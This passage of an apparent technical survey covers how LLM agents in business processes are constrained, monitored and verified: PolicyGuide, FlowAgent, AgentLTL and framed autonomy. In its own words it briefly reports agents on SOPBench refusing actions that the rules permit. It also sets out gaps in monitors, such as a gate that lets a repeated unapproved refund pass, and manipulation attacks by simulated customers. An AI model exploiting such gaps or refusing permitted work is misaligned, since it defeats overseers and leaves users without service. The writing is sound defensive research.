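Blueprints fix the order of the steps and also turn rules into code. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) isolates the effect of fixing the order. It compares two versions of a system that translated programs from a standard test suite into Python from COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on. Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools, but ordinary code controlled when to edit, validate, test and retry in one version, while the model controlled this in the other.

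*Accuracy* in the table is the share of tests on which the translated program gives the same output as the original. *Success* is the share of runs that produce a program that passes all its tests. Each cell gives the percentage for the fixed version, then the percentage for the model-led version.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst tenth of runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6 / 96.4 | 95.3 / 94.9 | 90.2 / 91.8 |
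| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9 / 96.4 | 95.6 / 95.1 | 91.0 / 93.7 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1 / 95.8 | 94.3 / 93.4 | 87.2 / 90.6 |

The fixed-order version was more accurate, including in bad runs, but every difference was below one percentage point. The model-led version produced a fully working program more often, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Lwin and Kumar emphasise the stability of the fixed-order version, but a team that needs a working translation would care more about how often it gets a fully working program.

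The fixed version's clearest advantage was its lower cost. It used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, and for programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost about 40 dollars instead of more than 140. A team could use part of that saving to rerun failed translations, which the tests already identify. Lwin also works at Astrio, the company that publishes the system's code.

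With a fixed order, the work took fewer resources and was a little steadier, but it was no more successful. In the travel test, the large gains came from constraints that the program checked itself.

### Agents inside BPMN engines

Companies that already run their processes on BPMN charts do not need to rewrite the charts as programs. In *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows*, Fillies, Fillies and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product SemTalk, which turns a chart into an executable graph. One box may run a script, another may wait for a person, and a third may call a language model with its own prompt and tools. The conditions at the × diamonds remain ordinary code. A language model can also call an entire process as a single tool, without being given its steps.

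Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, give the model more influence over the route. Their system, CUGA FLO, was developed at IBM and surrounds an existing workflow engine with three kinds of agent:

- A *task agent* does the work of one box.
- A *decision agent* chooses a path at a splitting diamond, after ordinary code has evaluated the diamond's condition.
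- A *flow agent* can change the course of the process at marked arrows, called hooks.

When a case reaches a hook, the engine pauses. The flow agent reads the case's state and history and a policy written in ordinary language. It then recommends one of seven interventions: continue, skip the next step, jump to another remaining step, swap two steps, remove a step, add a step, or end the process. Ordinary code checks the recommendation against a list of permitted interventions. If the recommendation is not on the list, the code substitutes a default such as "continue".

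In the worked example, a loan applicant has a credit score of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.6, so the decision agent chooses the approval path. A hook on that path applies a policy that places the applicant under a regulatory restriction, and the flow agent jumps to the rejection step. The bank can change the policy without redrawing the chart.

This flexibility weakens the engine's control over the order of steps. The loan process forbids "skip" but permits "jump", and a jump can pass over any number of steps. In the shop, a flow agent with the same permissions could jump from *identify* to *refund* without approval. The default, "continue", can also be dangerous, because it lets the refund go ahead if a policy calls for ending a suspicious case but the permission list forbids ending it. A separate check on the refund call would prevent both problems.

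The papers on SemTalk and CUGA FLO include no benchmark results. They show how to build such systems, but not whether the agents complete more cases or break fewer rules than agents without an engine.

### A model that follows a written procedure

A written procedure is much easier to produce than a program, since many companies already have one for their staff. *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) gave a language model an indented text procedure for helping sellers on the shopping site Flipkart. Before each step, the model read the procedure and a log of earlier events, then chose the next step. Over 1,221 simulated steps, GPT-3.5 chose correctly 56.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97.8 percent. If errors were independent, an agent with the higher accuracy would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 80 percent of the time.

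Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, start from BPMN charts instead. Their software, built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, turns each chart into a set of tools and a prompt that the agent follows. On ten processes with 9 to 52 elements, these agents scored 9 to 20 percentage points higher on exact tool use than agents that the general coding assistants Roo and Cline built from the same charts. The study compares ways to build an agent that follows a procedure. Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed graph could also have run these processes, since all were deterministic, but they did not include one in the comparison.

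Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, come closer to comparing a written procedure with control by code. Their agents handled 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The three agents received different help:

| Agent | Instructions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the benchmark's standard prompt | the model chooses freely |
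| Declarative | the same prompt and three advice files, about 4,600 tokens in total, on banking procedures, conversation and searching | the model chooses freely |
| Imperative | the same prompt, a short instruction for the current phase and a list of pending tasks | code moves the agent from phase to phase and limits its tools in each |

"Declarative" here means advice in ordinary language, not formal constraints such as those of DECLARE. Each agent ran with five models under two conditions. Either the prompt contained exactly the documents needed for the task, or the agent had to search for them. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the baseline, declarative and imperative agents, in that order.

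| Model | Documents supplied | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 46.2 / 48.4 / 20.0 | 21.1 / 20.0 / 7.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 52.7 / 49.5 / 38.8 | 14.7 / 18.9 / 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1 / 28.1 / 14.7 | 5.2 / 10.4 / 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8 / 17.7 / 18.8 | 7.3 / 14.6 / 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 / 15.6 / 5.3 | 6.2 / 6.2 / 4.2 |

The imperative agent did worse than the baseline in eight of the ten pairs of model and condition. In the other two, it completed one more task than the baseline with Gemini and two more with Qwen. Lim and colleagues have cost figures for six of the ten pairs. The imperative agent did worse in all six and was also more expensive in five of them.

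The experiment compared banking advice with a generic conversation plan, rather than the same procedure in two forms, so it doesn't show that process models make agents worse. The imperative agent's phases were greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation, which describe almost any service conversation. Apart from a few rules for ordering requests, they didn't cover how to do banking tasks such as disputing a charge or closing an account. Those instructions were in files that only the declarative agent received.

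The advice files helped only when the agent had to search for documents. With the right documents already in the prompt, the declarative agent passed 36 tasks that the baseline failed and failed 49 that the baseline passed. When the agents had to search, the counts were 37 and 22. The change between the two conditions is statistically significant (p = 0.016), although neither result is significant alone. A written procedure seems to help mainly when the agent would otherwise lack the information in it.

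### A check in the wrong place

The imperative agent was supposed to verify a customer's identity before changing any data. Its code checked this in the execution phase rather than at each tool call, so an unverified change could go through if the code had assigned the wrong phase. With DeepSeek v4 Pro and the documents supplied, the imperative agent made an unverified change in 4.4 percent of tasks, and the baseline did so in 4.3 percent.

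Lim and colleagues then removed the phases and attached the same requirement to the tool calls. All 467 changes came after verification. The agent passed 49.0 percent of tasks, about the same as the baseline's 46.2 percent and far more than the imperative agent's 20.0 percent. The test covered one model and one condition, but it suggests that the phases and tool restrictions caused the failures, not the verification rule.

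The phases reduced unverified changes by Claude Haiku 4.5. With the documents supplied, the model made an unverified change in 41.7 percent of baseline tasks. This fell to 11.7 percent with the phases and 15.6 percent with the advice files, but in both cases the model also completed fewer tasks than in the baseline.

### A verifier that advises the agent

PolicyGuide leaves the agent free to act but takes over the job of remembering where it is. Its designers, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, first have GPT-5.4 turn a company's policy into a workflow graph, which they check by hand against the policy. Each node contains a step and a condition for treating it as complete. During a conversation, the system works as follows:

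1. Whenever the customer writes, a second language model, the verifier, reads the conversation, the tool results and a saved record of each request's position in the graph.
2. The verifier updates the list of requests, adding new ones and dropping abandoned ones.
3. For each request, it moves forward from the saved position for as long as the nodes' conditions hold. It accepts a fact only if a tool result confirms it, but takes the customer's word for choices and consent.
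4. At the first node whose condition does not hold, it stops and writes advice about the missing step.
5. Ordinary code saves the new positions and adds the advice to the agent's input before the agent replies.

When a shop customer has identified herself and wants a refund, the verifier stops at the approval node and advises the agent to seek approval. If the agent calls *refund* anyway, the software removes the call and consults the verifier again.

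PolicyGuide's gate is advisory and does not guarantee that the agent follows the approval rule. After one interception, it stays off until the customer writes again, so an agent that immediately repeats the unapproved refund will succeed. The software also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails.

### When a verifier has to intervene

Kang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a verifier must act. Let V be the set of prefixes that can still grow into a complete trace allowed by the graph. A *first deviation* is a pair (σ, e) in which σ is in V, e is an action the agent could take next, and σ followed by e is no longer in V. Let D be the set of all first deviations that can occur, and C the set of those before which the verifier fires. Then the verifier keeps every run inside V if and only if

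C = D.

The proof assumes that the verifier is always right, that the agent cannot override it, and that customers' messages and tool results never take a run out of V. A run then stays in V if the verifier fires before every first deviation, because it blocks each action that would leave V. If the verifier misses one, the agent can reach σ and then do e, which takes the run out of V, and as with any violation of a safety property, no later action can repair this.

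The theorem explains why a guard that checks only data-changing calls can be insufficient. Such a guard ensures that the agent follows the procedure only if every possible first deviation is a call it checks. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, an agent helps customers repair their phone service. The policy may require it to check the connection, ask the customer to change a setting and then check again. The customer changes the setting on her own phone, so the agent can skip a check without making a call that the guard checks.

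PolicyGuide does not meet the theorem's conditions either. It runs when the customer writes, but the agent may take several actions before the next message and can ignore the advice. MENTOR cannot make the agent finish its task, and neither could a verifier that met the conditions.

### PolicyGuide's results

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded in all four trials. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same team, has a second model check each call that changes data. The last column shows how much of the policy consists of ordering rules, which require one action to follow the outcome of another.

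| Domain | Tasks | No guidance | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | Order-bound rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 | 54.0% |
| Airline | 50 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 4.7% |
| Retail | 114 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 3.6% |

PolicyGuide more than tripled the telecom score (95 percent confidence interval for the gain: 32 to 53 percentage points). Its 1.8-point gain in retail is indistinguishable from zero. On the airline tasks, it clearly beat the unguided agent but did not clearly beat PolicyGuard.

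τ²-bench scores outcomes but not the order of steps, so two of the researchers wrote separate checks of the telecom procedure and applied them to 160 runs per system. The agent reached the right outcome with the steps in the right order in 56.2 percent of runs with PolicyGuide, 17.5 percent without guidance and 13.1 percent with PolicyGuard.

PolicyGuide also made the agent harder to manipulate. In a test of only 20 airline tasks, simulated customers invented reasons why they were eligible for something. These attacks succeeded in 8.7 percent of trials with PolicyGuide, 12.5 percent with PolicyGuard and 20.0 percent with the unguided agent.

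Guidance from the verifier added 34 to 56 cents to the cost of each task, and conversations took about five and a half times as long. A shop with a policy like the retail one would see almost no improvement in reliability in return.

### Who keeps track of progress?

PolicyGuide combines a graph with a separate verifier, and either could be responsible for the telecom result. Kang and colleagues tested each without the other on 40 of the telecom tasks. The table again gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded in all four trials.

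| | Policy as text | Policy also compiled into a graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps track itself | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| A separate verifier advises the agent | 35.0 | 67.5 |

The graph alone added three tasks and the verifier alone added four, but together they added 17. Results from two other systems on the same 40 tasks fit this pattern. PolicyGuard reached 32.5 percent. FlowAgent, an earlier system in which code controls an agent's tool calls according to a workflow description, reached 35.0 percent. FlowAgent had the same graph in its own notation, but the acting model still had to read and follow the workflow.

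On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph into the agent's prompt lowered the score from 57.5 to 35.0 percent. A detailed workflow may help a verifier that only has to follow it, but hinder an agent that must also talk to the customer and choose tools.

The experiment cannot show exactly which part of the tracking matters, because removing the verifier also removed the saved positions and the gate, and removing the graph left the verifier with no positions to save. But it does suggest that a company should not expect much from pasting a workflow graph into a prompt.

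Tracking an agent's progress from outside works only if the record is accurate. Outside code also tracked the imperative bank agent's progress, but it sometimes assigned the wrong phase and then withheld the tools the agent needed. A blueprint largely avoids this problem because its program carries out the steps itself instead of inferring them from a conversation. The successful check on the bank's tool calls depended only on whether a verification had been logged.

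### Order and predictability

The share of rules that depend on the order of steps explains part of the difference between PolicyGuide's domains. If a rule requires only that certain facts hold before a refund, a guard can check them all at the refund call, but an agent can go wrong long before any guarded call when each step depends on the result of the last. The graph also improved the verifier's results most in telecom, by 32.5 points on the 40-task subset, compared with 10 points on the airline tasks and 15 on the retail subset.

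Order cannot fully explain why some scores rose more than others. The airline and retail policies have almost the same share of order-bound rules, but the airline score rose by 16 points and the retail score by only 2. The unguided agent also did worst in telecom, which left the most room for improvement. Three domains are too few to separate the effects of order and difficulty.

A task's predictability matters more when an engine chooses the route, because the designer must know the steps before the run begins. Qiu and colleagues tried their blueprints on two further benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that follow a few fixed patterns, the blueprint completed 97.0 percent of tasks and ReAct 91.0 percent. ScienceWorld has simulated science experiments, some of which require discoveries that no fixed procedure can anticipate. The blueprint solved 17 of 30 tasks there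 and ReAct 13, but both failed on problems such as growing plants and working out how traits are inherited.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that blueprints help more when the task is better defined. The failures support this, although the gain was larger on ScienceWorld, where ReAct had more room for improvement. The COBOL study also qualifies the conclusion a little, because models that could choose their own repairs produced working programs slightly more often, even though the task was highly structured.

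The shop's refund procedure is predictable, but its rules about which step comes first all concern a few calls that an enforcer can check directly, so steering the whole conversation would add little protection. If the shop also helped customers repair faulty cameras, the agent would have to diagnose, instruct and test in sequence, often without making any call that changes data. This work resembles the telecom tasks, and a tracked workflow would be more likely to be worth using for it.

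## How tightly should the limits be drawn?

The shop could prescribe every step of a refund conversation, or it could forbid only unapproved refunds and leave the rest to the agent. Most workable limits fall between these two.

### Tightness and strictness

One set of limits is tighter than another if it permits only traces that the other also permits, but not all of them (L₁ ⊊ L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the respective sets of permitted traces). The sequence model is tighter than the two refund rules because the one trace it accepts satisfies both. Many limits cannot be ranked this way. The trace ⟨refund, confirm⟩ satisfies only the confirmation rule and ⟨approve, refund⟩ only the approval rule, so neither rule is tighter than the other.

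Strictness is how severely the enforcer responds when the agent attempts something outside the limits, and it is separate from how tightly those limits are drawn. The enforcer might log the attempt, warn the agent, block the call or end the run. A team can combine a very tight process model with a monitor that only logs deviations, or a single loose rule with an enforcer that ends the run at the first breach.

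### Two kinds of error

Limits can err by permitting a harmful trace or forbidding a useful one. Let H be the set of harmful traces, U the set of useful ones, and L the set that the limits permit. The harmful traces permitted are L ∩ H, and the useful traces forbidden are U ∖ L. Tightening the limits removes traces from L, so it never enlarges L ∩ H and never shrinks U ∖ L.

A well-chosen rule can reduce one error without increasing the other. For example, if the two refund rules are joined by a third that requires identification before the refund, the new rule removes only orderings in which the agent pays somebody it has not identified. Also requiring identification before approval removes a harmless ordering. The number of traces a rule removes is therefore a poor guide to its quality, because it matters which traces they are.

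Loosening the rules does not help with an agent that refuses what they already permit, as the prompted agents on SOPBench often did.

### Framed autonomy

Researchers in business process management discuss this choice under the name *framed autonomy*. In *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Fournier and colleagues (2022) describe software that runs a process largely by itself inside a frame, or "maximal permissive boundary". They compare this to supervisory control, the theory of least restrictive supervisors, but consider their setting harder because a frame can also contain goals and soft constraints, and can change.

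The running example is a company that delivers perishable goods in refrigerated trucks. When a truck's cooling fails, the system has to decide whether to repair it, send a replacement or drive on. It repairs the cooling at once if the freight is too valuable to risk, and delivers first if speed matters most and the destination is near. The frame can range from a complete BPMN chart, which leaves little to decide, to goals alone.

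Dumas and colleagues give a Petri net as an example of tight framing and a set of temporal constraints as an example of loose framing. Either notation can express both kinds of framing, but people usually write Petri nets tightly and temporal constraints loosely.

The system may also change its own frame, within the limits of *meta-framing*, which determines which parts the system may alter and which only a person may. For example, the system could accept temperature deviations of up to 10 percent but have to notify someone of larger ones. A designer needs to measure such deviations from the original limit, because if each change started from the last, ten increases of 10 percent would multiply the limit by about 2.6.

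The 2026 manifesto by Calvanese and colleagues separates two kinds of frame. A *normative* frame contains obligations, permissions and prohibitions. An *operational* frame contains the steps for getting the work done. In their example, an agent at a university must reject any student assignment that arrives after the deadline, which is a normative requirement. An operational frame could add three steps for each rejection:

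1. Retrieve the student's name and ID.
2. Record them in the database.
3. Email the student about the rejection.

The university could replace these steps with one prohibition: the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent can then send the email and update the database in either order.

However, the prohibition drops the duties to inform and record as well as the order of the steps. It is written (¬delete) W inform, so an agent that never deletes anything satisfies it without telling the student or recording the rejection. To free the order but keep the duties, the university needs two obligations instead, response(reject, inform) and response(reject, record). Anyone who loosens a procedure should check which steps were duties and which were there only to keep the order.

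Removing the steps also removes the description of the agent's goal. A chart implies a goal, because every path leads to it, but an agent can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Autonomy in Business Process Execution* that an agent needs an explicit goal to have as much autonomy as a normative frame allows.

### Planning inside a frame

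An agent with a loose frame has to find a way to finish that complies with the frame's rules. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can find one. Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues (2026) apply a planner to frames whose rules cover times and measurements as well as the order of events in *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning*.

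Their example is the treatment of a broken hip. A Petri net gives the main route from assessment through the decision to operate, anaesthesia and surgery to physiotherapy and discharge. Three constraints apply as well:

- If the patient's temperature is at most 37 °C, surgery must follow within 36 hours of the assessment.
- A patient who weighs 100 kg or more must receive at least 100 micrograms of anaesthetic, at least two hours before surgery.
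- No chest X-ray may come after the decision to operate, since the decision should take its result into account.

Suppose the assessment took place at hour 0 and found a temperature of 37 °C, the doctors decided to operate at hour 4, and the X-ray came at hour 16. The planner works as follows:

1. It turns the net and each constraint into an automaton with a clock and conditions on the data.
2. It replays the events so far exactly as they happened, because nobody can change them.
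3. It searches for further actions that bring every automaton into an accepting state.
4. Where a breach is unavoidable, it may *reset* the broken automaton to its starting state, at a price.
5. It returns the cheapest sequence it finds.

Here the X-ray came too late, so the planner must incur the penalty for one reset, but it can still meet every other requirement. Surgery must take place by hour 36, and a heavy patient needs the anaesthetic by hour 34.

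The penalties determine how strictly the planner follows the rules. In the experiments, the penalty was 1,000 for a reset and 10 for each unit of waiting, so the planner would break a rule once rather than wait more than 100 units. A rule that must never be broken needs a penalty larger than that of any possible delay. Wittlinger and colleagues also observe that the planner may avoid triggering a constraint if that reduces waiting. For example, if it were free to choose the weight recorded for the surgery, it could pick 99 kg so that the rule about anaesthetic didn't apply, which is why such facts have to come from the patient's record.

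They timed the method on 336 combinations of nets, constraints and partial traces, with at most seven constraints and 13 activities in a net. The average search time never rose much above a second. Preparing the problem took between 2 and 34 seconds, and more constraints and parallel branches made it take longer. That is acceptable for a hospital case that lasts days, but slow for a chat with a customer. The frames were synthetic, and the evaluation did not measure the quality of the advice.

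The plan also assumes that each action works as intended. Unlike a shield, the planner does not prepare for the worst that could happen in the environment, so it would have to plan again if an operating theatre were closed. The plan differs from a forecast too, because software trained on past cases predicts the most likely continuation, even if hospitals usually break a rule at that point.

### Several agents in one frame

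A frame can apply to each agent or to the process they share. Suppose two refund agents are together allowed to pay out at most 1,000 euros a day. The simplest way to enforce this is to give each a limit of 500, which needs no communication between them. But this is stricter than the shared limit, because it forbids one agent from paying 700 on a day when the other pays 100, although the total is only 800. A 600/400 split would give one agent more freedom and the other less, so no single split is more permissive than all the others.

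In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) find the same difficulty in a much more general setting. They describe each agent by its permitted *strategies*, where a strategy determines the agent's next action after any history. If every agent must be certain to reach its goal, permitting one agent more strategies can mean permitting another fewer, and how to choose among the possible divisions is an open question. If each agent instead only has to make its best effort, a single solution gives every agent the most freedom. An agent makes its best effort when no other strategy would succeed in all the same circumstances as its own and in some others too.

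Their example concerns travel expenses. A traveller labels each claim "customer-facing" or "internal". An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing claims, a manager decides on internal ones, and nobody verifies the label. When all three make their best effort, the traveller sends well-documented claims to the handler and badly documented ones to the manager, who may still approve them. Every step complies with the process, yet the weakest claims avoid the document check. The frame is loose at the one point where a self-interested agent gains from it, and requiring documents on both routes would close the gap.

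De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) trace a breach to one agent. Software compares the history so far with the strategies each agent may use. If none of an agent's permitted strategies could have produced that history, the agent is responsible, and its latest move is the cause. For example, if the traveller may use only strategies that guarantee approval, on the assumption that the manager rejects everything, then choosing the internal route is a breach, even though the process chart allows it.

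Constructing this check can take time doubly exponential in the size of the specification. Running it then takes time proportional to the length of the history. The theory assumes that every agent sees the whole trace, which is unrealistic when the agents belong to different companies.

### Arguments for loose and tight limits

The main argument for loose limits is that nobody can foresee every case. A customer booking a hospital appointment may stop to ask about her symptoms and then want to continue. In a simple chart with ten steps, allowing this one digression at any point takes twenty more arrows, ten out and ten back. But some unforeseen cases are harmful, so loose limits are safe only if their author has thought of every harm. Xiao and colleagues' contracts missed a quarter of the unsafe SOPBench runs, and they attributed those misses to absent rules. Loose limits are therefore least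 risky where people can undo what the agent does.

Loose limits also cause fewer needless blocks, which waste time and may leave a customer without help. How much this matters depends on how the agent responds. If it reads the explanation for the block and finds a permitted route, a needless block adds one extra call.

Supporters of tight limits value predictability. Staff who know the next step can prepare for it, and an auditor can compare a run with one prescribed path. But a monitor can check loose rules just as mechanically if the log is complete. A prescribed path also does little to constrain the content of each step, so an agent can take every step in order and still refund the wrong amount.

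A stronger argument for tight limits is that they leave fewer gaps. They block any action their author did not include, which also contains the damage if an attacker manipulates the agent. Calvanese and colleagues recommend restricting agents to predefined calls for this reason, but warn that overly rigid guardrails limit an agent's ability to adapt. Tight limits can also block the safest response. If the shop's chart has no step for reporting suspected fraud, an agent that notices a stolen account can only continue with the refund or stop.

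### FlowAgent: customers who leave the workflow

*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents handle customers who do not follow the procedure. Its system makes only part of a workflow binding. Each tool has a list of steps that must come first, so in the hospital example the agent cannot look for appointments before it has checked the department. The rest of the procedure is written in the model's prompt in a mixture of ordinary language and code. Before each decision, the model receives a list of the steps that are not yet available, and afterwards the software rejects any step whose prerequisites are missing. Answering an unrelated question has no prerequisites, so the agent can do it at any point.

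The test used three collections of workflows: 26 from the public dataset SGD, 24 from another called STAR, and six based on the team's own business cases. A language model played the customers, and another judged whether each conversation achieved its main aim. In one set of conversations the customers cooperated. In the other they departed from the workflow in three ways:

- They changed their request, for example by choosing a different hospital or cancelling.
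- They skipped steps or went back to earlier ones.
- They avoided the agent's questions by changing the subject.

Shi and colleagues use success with cooperative customers to measure compliance and success with other customers to measure flexibility. The table gives the percentage of successful conversations. The comparison agents had the whole workflow in their prompt, as text, code or a flowchart. Each of their cells shows the best result from the three formats.

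| Model and dataset | Cooperative: prompt only | Cooperative: FlowAgent | Departing: prompt only | Departing: FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own cases | 62.5 | 67.7 | 18.2 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o, STAR | 40.2 | 42.8 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o, SGD | 34.6 | 32.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2-72B, own cases | 41.7 | 44.3 | 17.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2-72B, STAR | 16.7 | 18.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2-72B, SGD | 28.8 | 30.8 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

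With cooperative customers, FlowAgent was slightly better in five of the six comparisons. With the others, it was better in all six and nearly twice as good in several. Enforcing prerequisites evidently did not make the agent worse at handling digressions. But with GPT-4o, FlowAgent's own success fell by more than half on the team's own cases and by more than three quarters on SGD and STAR, which does not fit the paper's description of the decline as slight.

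The digressions themselves were no harder to handle than ordinary turns. When Qwen2-72B had to produce only the next reply in a prepared conversation, FlowAgent passed 72 percent of the turns with digressions in the team's own cases and 68 percent of the ordinary ones. Mistakes probably accumulated over whole conversations, which averaged about 30 turns.

Shi and colleagues also removed the controls one after another, again with departing customers. Without the rejections, success on the team's own cases dropped from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. Without the advance notices as well, it dropped to 43.8 percent. Removing the rejections had a larger effect on SGD, where success halved from 16.7 to 8.3 percent. The starting scores in this test do not match those in the table, so only the differences are informative.

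None of the comparison agents followed a rigid chart enforced by code. The experiment therefore supports using firm prerequisites rather than a prompt alone, but it does not measure the drawbacks of a tighter frame. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

### AgentLTL: how hard to respond

*AgentLTL* (2026) holds the limits fixed and varies the strictness. Seven models worked through 12 kinds of procedure that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools performed simple arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so a model could not rely on knowledge of the subject. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings:

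- *Baseline*: the software scores the finished run and does not intervene.
- *Block-and-warn*: the software blocks a violating call and explains why, but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it.
- *Soft-block*: the software blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Despite its name, this is the strictest setting.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

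C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules).

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

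Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the other two already had the highest baseline scores. Average compliance across the models was 0.76 without intervention, 0.85 with block-and-warn and 0.75 with soft-block. The paper reports that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but the scores in its table show only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi).

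Ending a run prevents the agent from correcting itself and leaves every later duty unmet, which lowers the score further. In the shop, an enforcer that ended a run while a refund was awaiting confirmation would make the breach of the confirmation rule permanent. *AgentLTL* acknowledges that stopping halfway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response may be to undo earlier steps or call a person.

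These results favour telling the agent why a call was blocked and giving it another chance, but they do not support letting a repeated call through, which would be reckless for an unapproved refund. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call, so blocking every attempt while letting the run continue might work as well, but the experiment did not test this.

*AgentLTL* derived the rules for each task from a single reference run, and every model scored lowest on the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 percent of baseline runs but passed only 15 percent of the checks on overall sequence. Some models issued calls together that the reference run made one after another. Breaking the order did no harm where the order was only a means to the answer, and looser rules would not have counted these breaches. Block-and-warn therefore raised accuracy by only about two percentage points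 on average.

### Teaching the rules instead of imposing them

The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. *AgentLTL* used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 300 short tasks. Compliance made up half of the reward, and a correct answer and similarity to the reference run made up a quarter each.

| Test | Correct answers before | After | Compliance before | After |
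|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures of a kind absent from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

The gains on new procedures and new names suggest that the model learned something general about following steps. On the full benchmark, it needed 9 tool calls per task instead of 50, but it still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching. Since the reward had three parts and the experiment used one model, the results do not show how much the compliance score alone contributed.

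At a compliance of about 0.8, the trained model still broke rules carrying a fifth of the total weight, so it still needs an enforcer, just as a reinforcement learner needs its shield after training. But a model that attempts fewer violations is blocked less often, so the shop can set firmer limits.

### Limits for the refund agent

How far the shop should restrict an action depends on how likely a mistake is and what it costs to put right. Let p be the probability that an attempted action is harmful, H the loss if the enforcer permits a harmful one, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Forbidding the action is worthwhile if

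pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (H + B).

Suppose a needless block takes up 5 euros of staff time and a wrongful refund loses 100 euros for good. The shop should then forbid refunds in any situation where more than about 5 percent of them would be wrongful. If it could reverse the payment for 2 euros, the threshold would be 71 percent. Actions that people can undo therefore need much less restriction. However, past frequencies can underestimate the share of wrongful refunds, because customers who discover a gap will use it, so the shop should set limits on irreversible actions with some margin.

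| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Limit | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | often not | fixed order around the payment | block every attempt; involve staff after three |
| Show order details | no | never before identification | block every attempt |
| Issue a voucher | until the customer spends it | none above 20 euros without approval | block and explain |
| Close an account | yes, by reopening it | never while a refund awaits confirmation | block and explain |
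| Search the help pages, ask questions | nothing to undo | none | log only |

The shop should fix only the refund's place in the sequence, after identification and approval and before the confirmation. Identification and approval can happen in either order, because an approval moves no money and staff can withdraw it. Each refund should need its own approval for that purchase and amount. If the agent does not send the confirmation, the enforcer does. When staff take over after three blocked attempts, the enforcer should first send any confirmation that is still due.

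Disclosing a customer's details is as irreversible as a payment, but it needs only one prohibition, not its own sequence, and the agent can look up orders at any later point in the conversation. A prohibition is also enough for vouchers and closures because staff can usually repair a mistake. The agent should be free to search, ask and explain in whatever order the customer's questions require.

The default for new tools can follow the same reasoning. A tool that moves money or reveals personal data would stay blocked until someone has written a limit for it, while one that only searches public pages could be available immediately.

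Staff will sometimes overrule a block, which shows where the limits are too tight. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish *adaptation*, a one-off departure in a single case, from *evolution*, a lasting change to the process, and suggest that adaptations that keep proving useful should become part of the process. If staff repeatedly approve 30-euro vouchers for late parcels, they can raise the limit for late parcels. The agent may propose such a change, but only staff should be able to alter the limits on payments.

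## How are the rules written, and how does the monitor know what happened?

Once the shop has chosen its limits, someone has to write them as formulas and connect each symbol to the shop's data. A mistake at this stage does not show up in the automaton, which can be a correct translation of the wrong formula, so the enforcer then enforces the wrong rule in every run.

The approval rule can fail in three ways. The formula may not match the policy. The symbol *approve* may be true when nobody has approved anything. The recorded events may also differ from what the agent actually caused.

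### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the shop's policy reads "Refunds need approval". At least four formulas could pass for a translation of it:

| Reading | ⟨identify⟩ | ⟨refund⟩ | ⟨approve⟩ | ⟨approve, refund, refund⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund before the first approval: (¬refund) W approve | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| The same, and every conversation needs an approval: (¬refund) U approve | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
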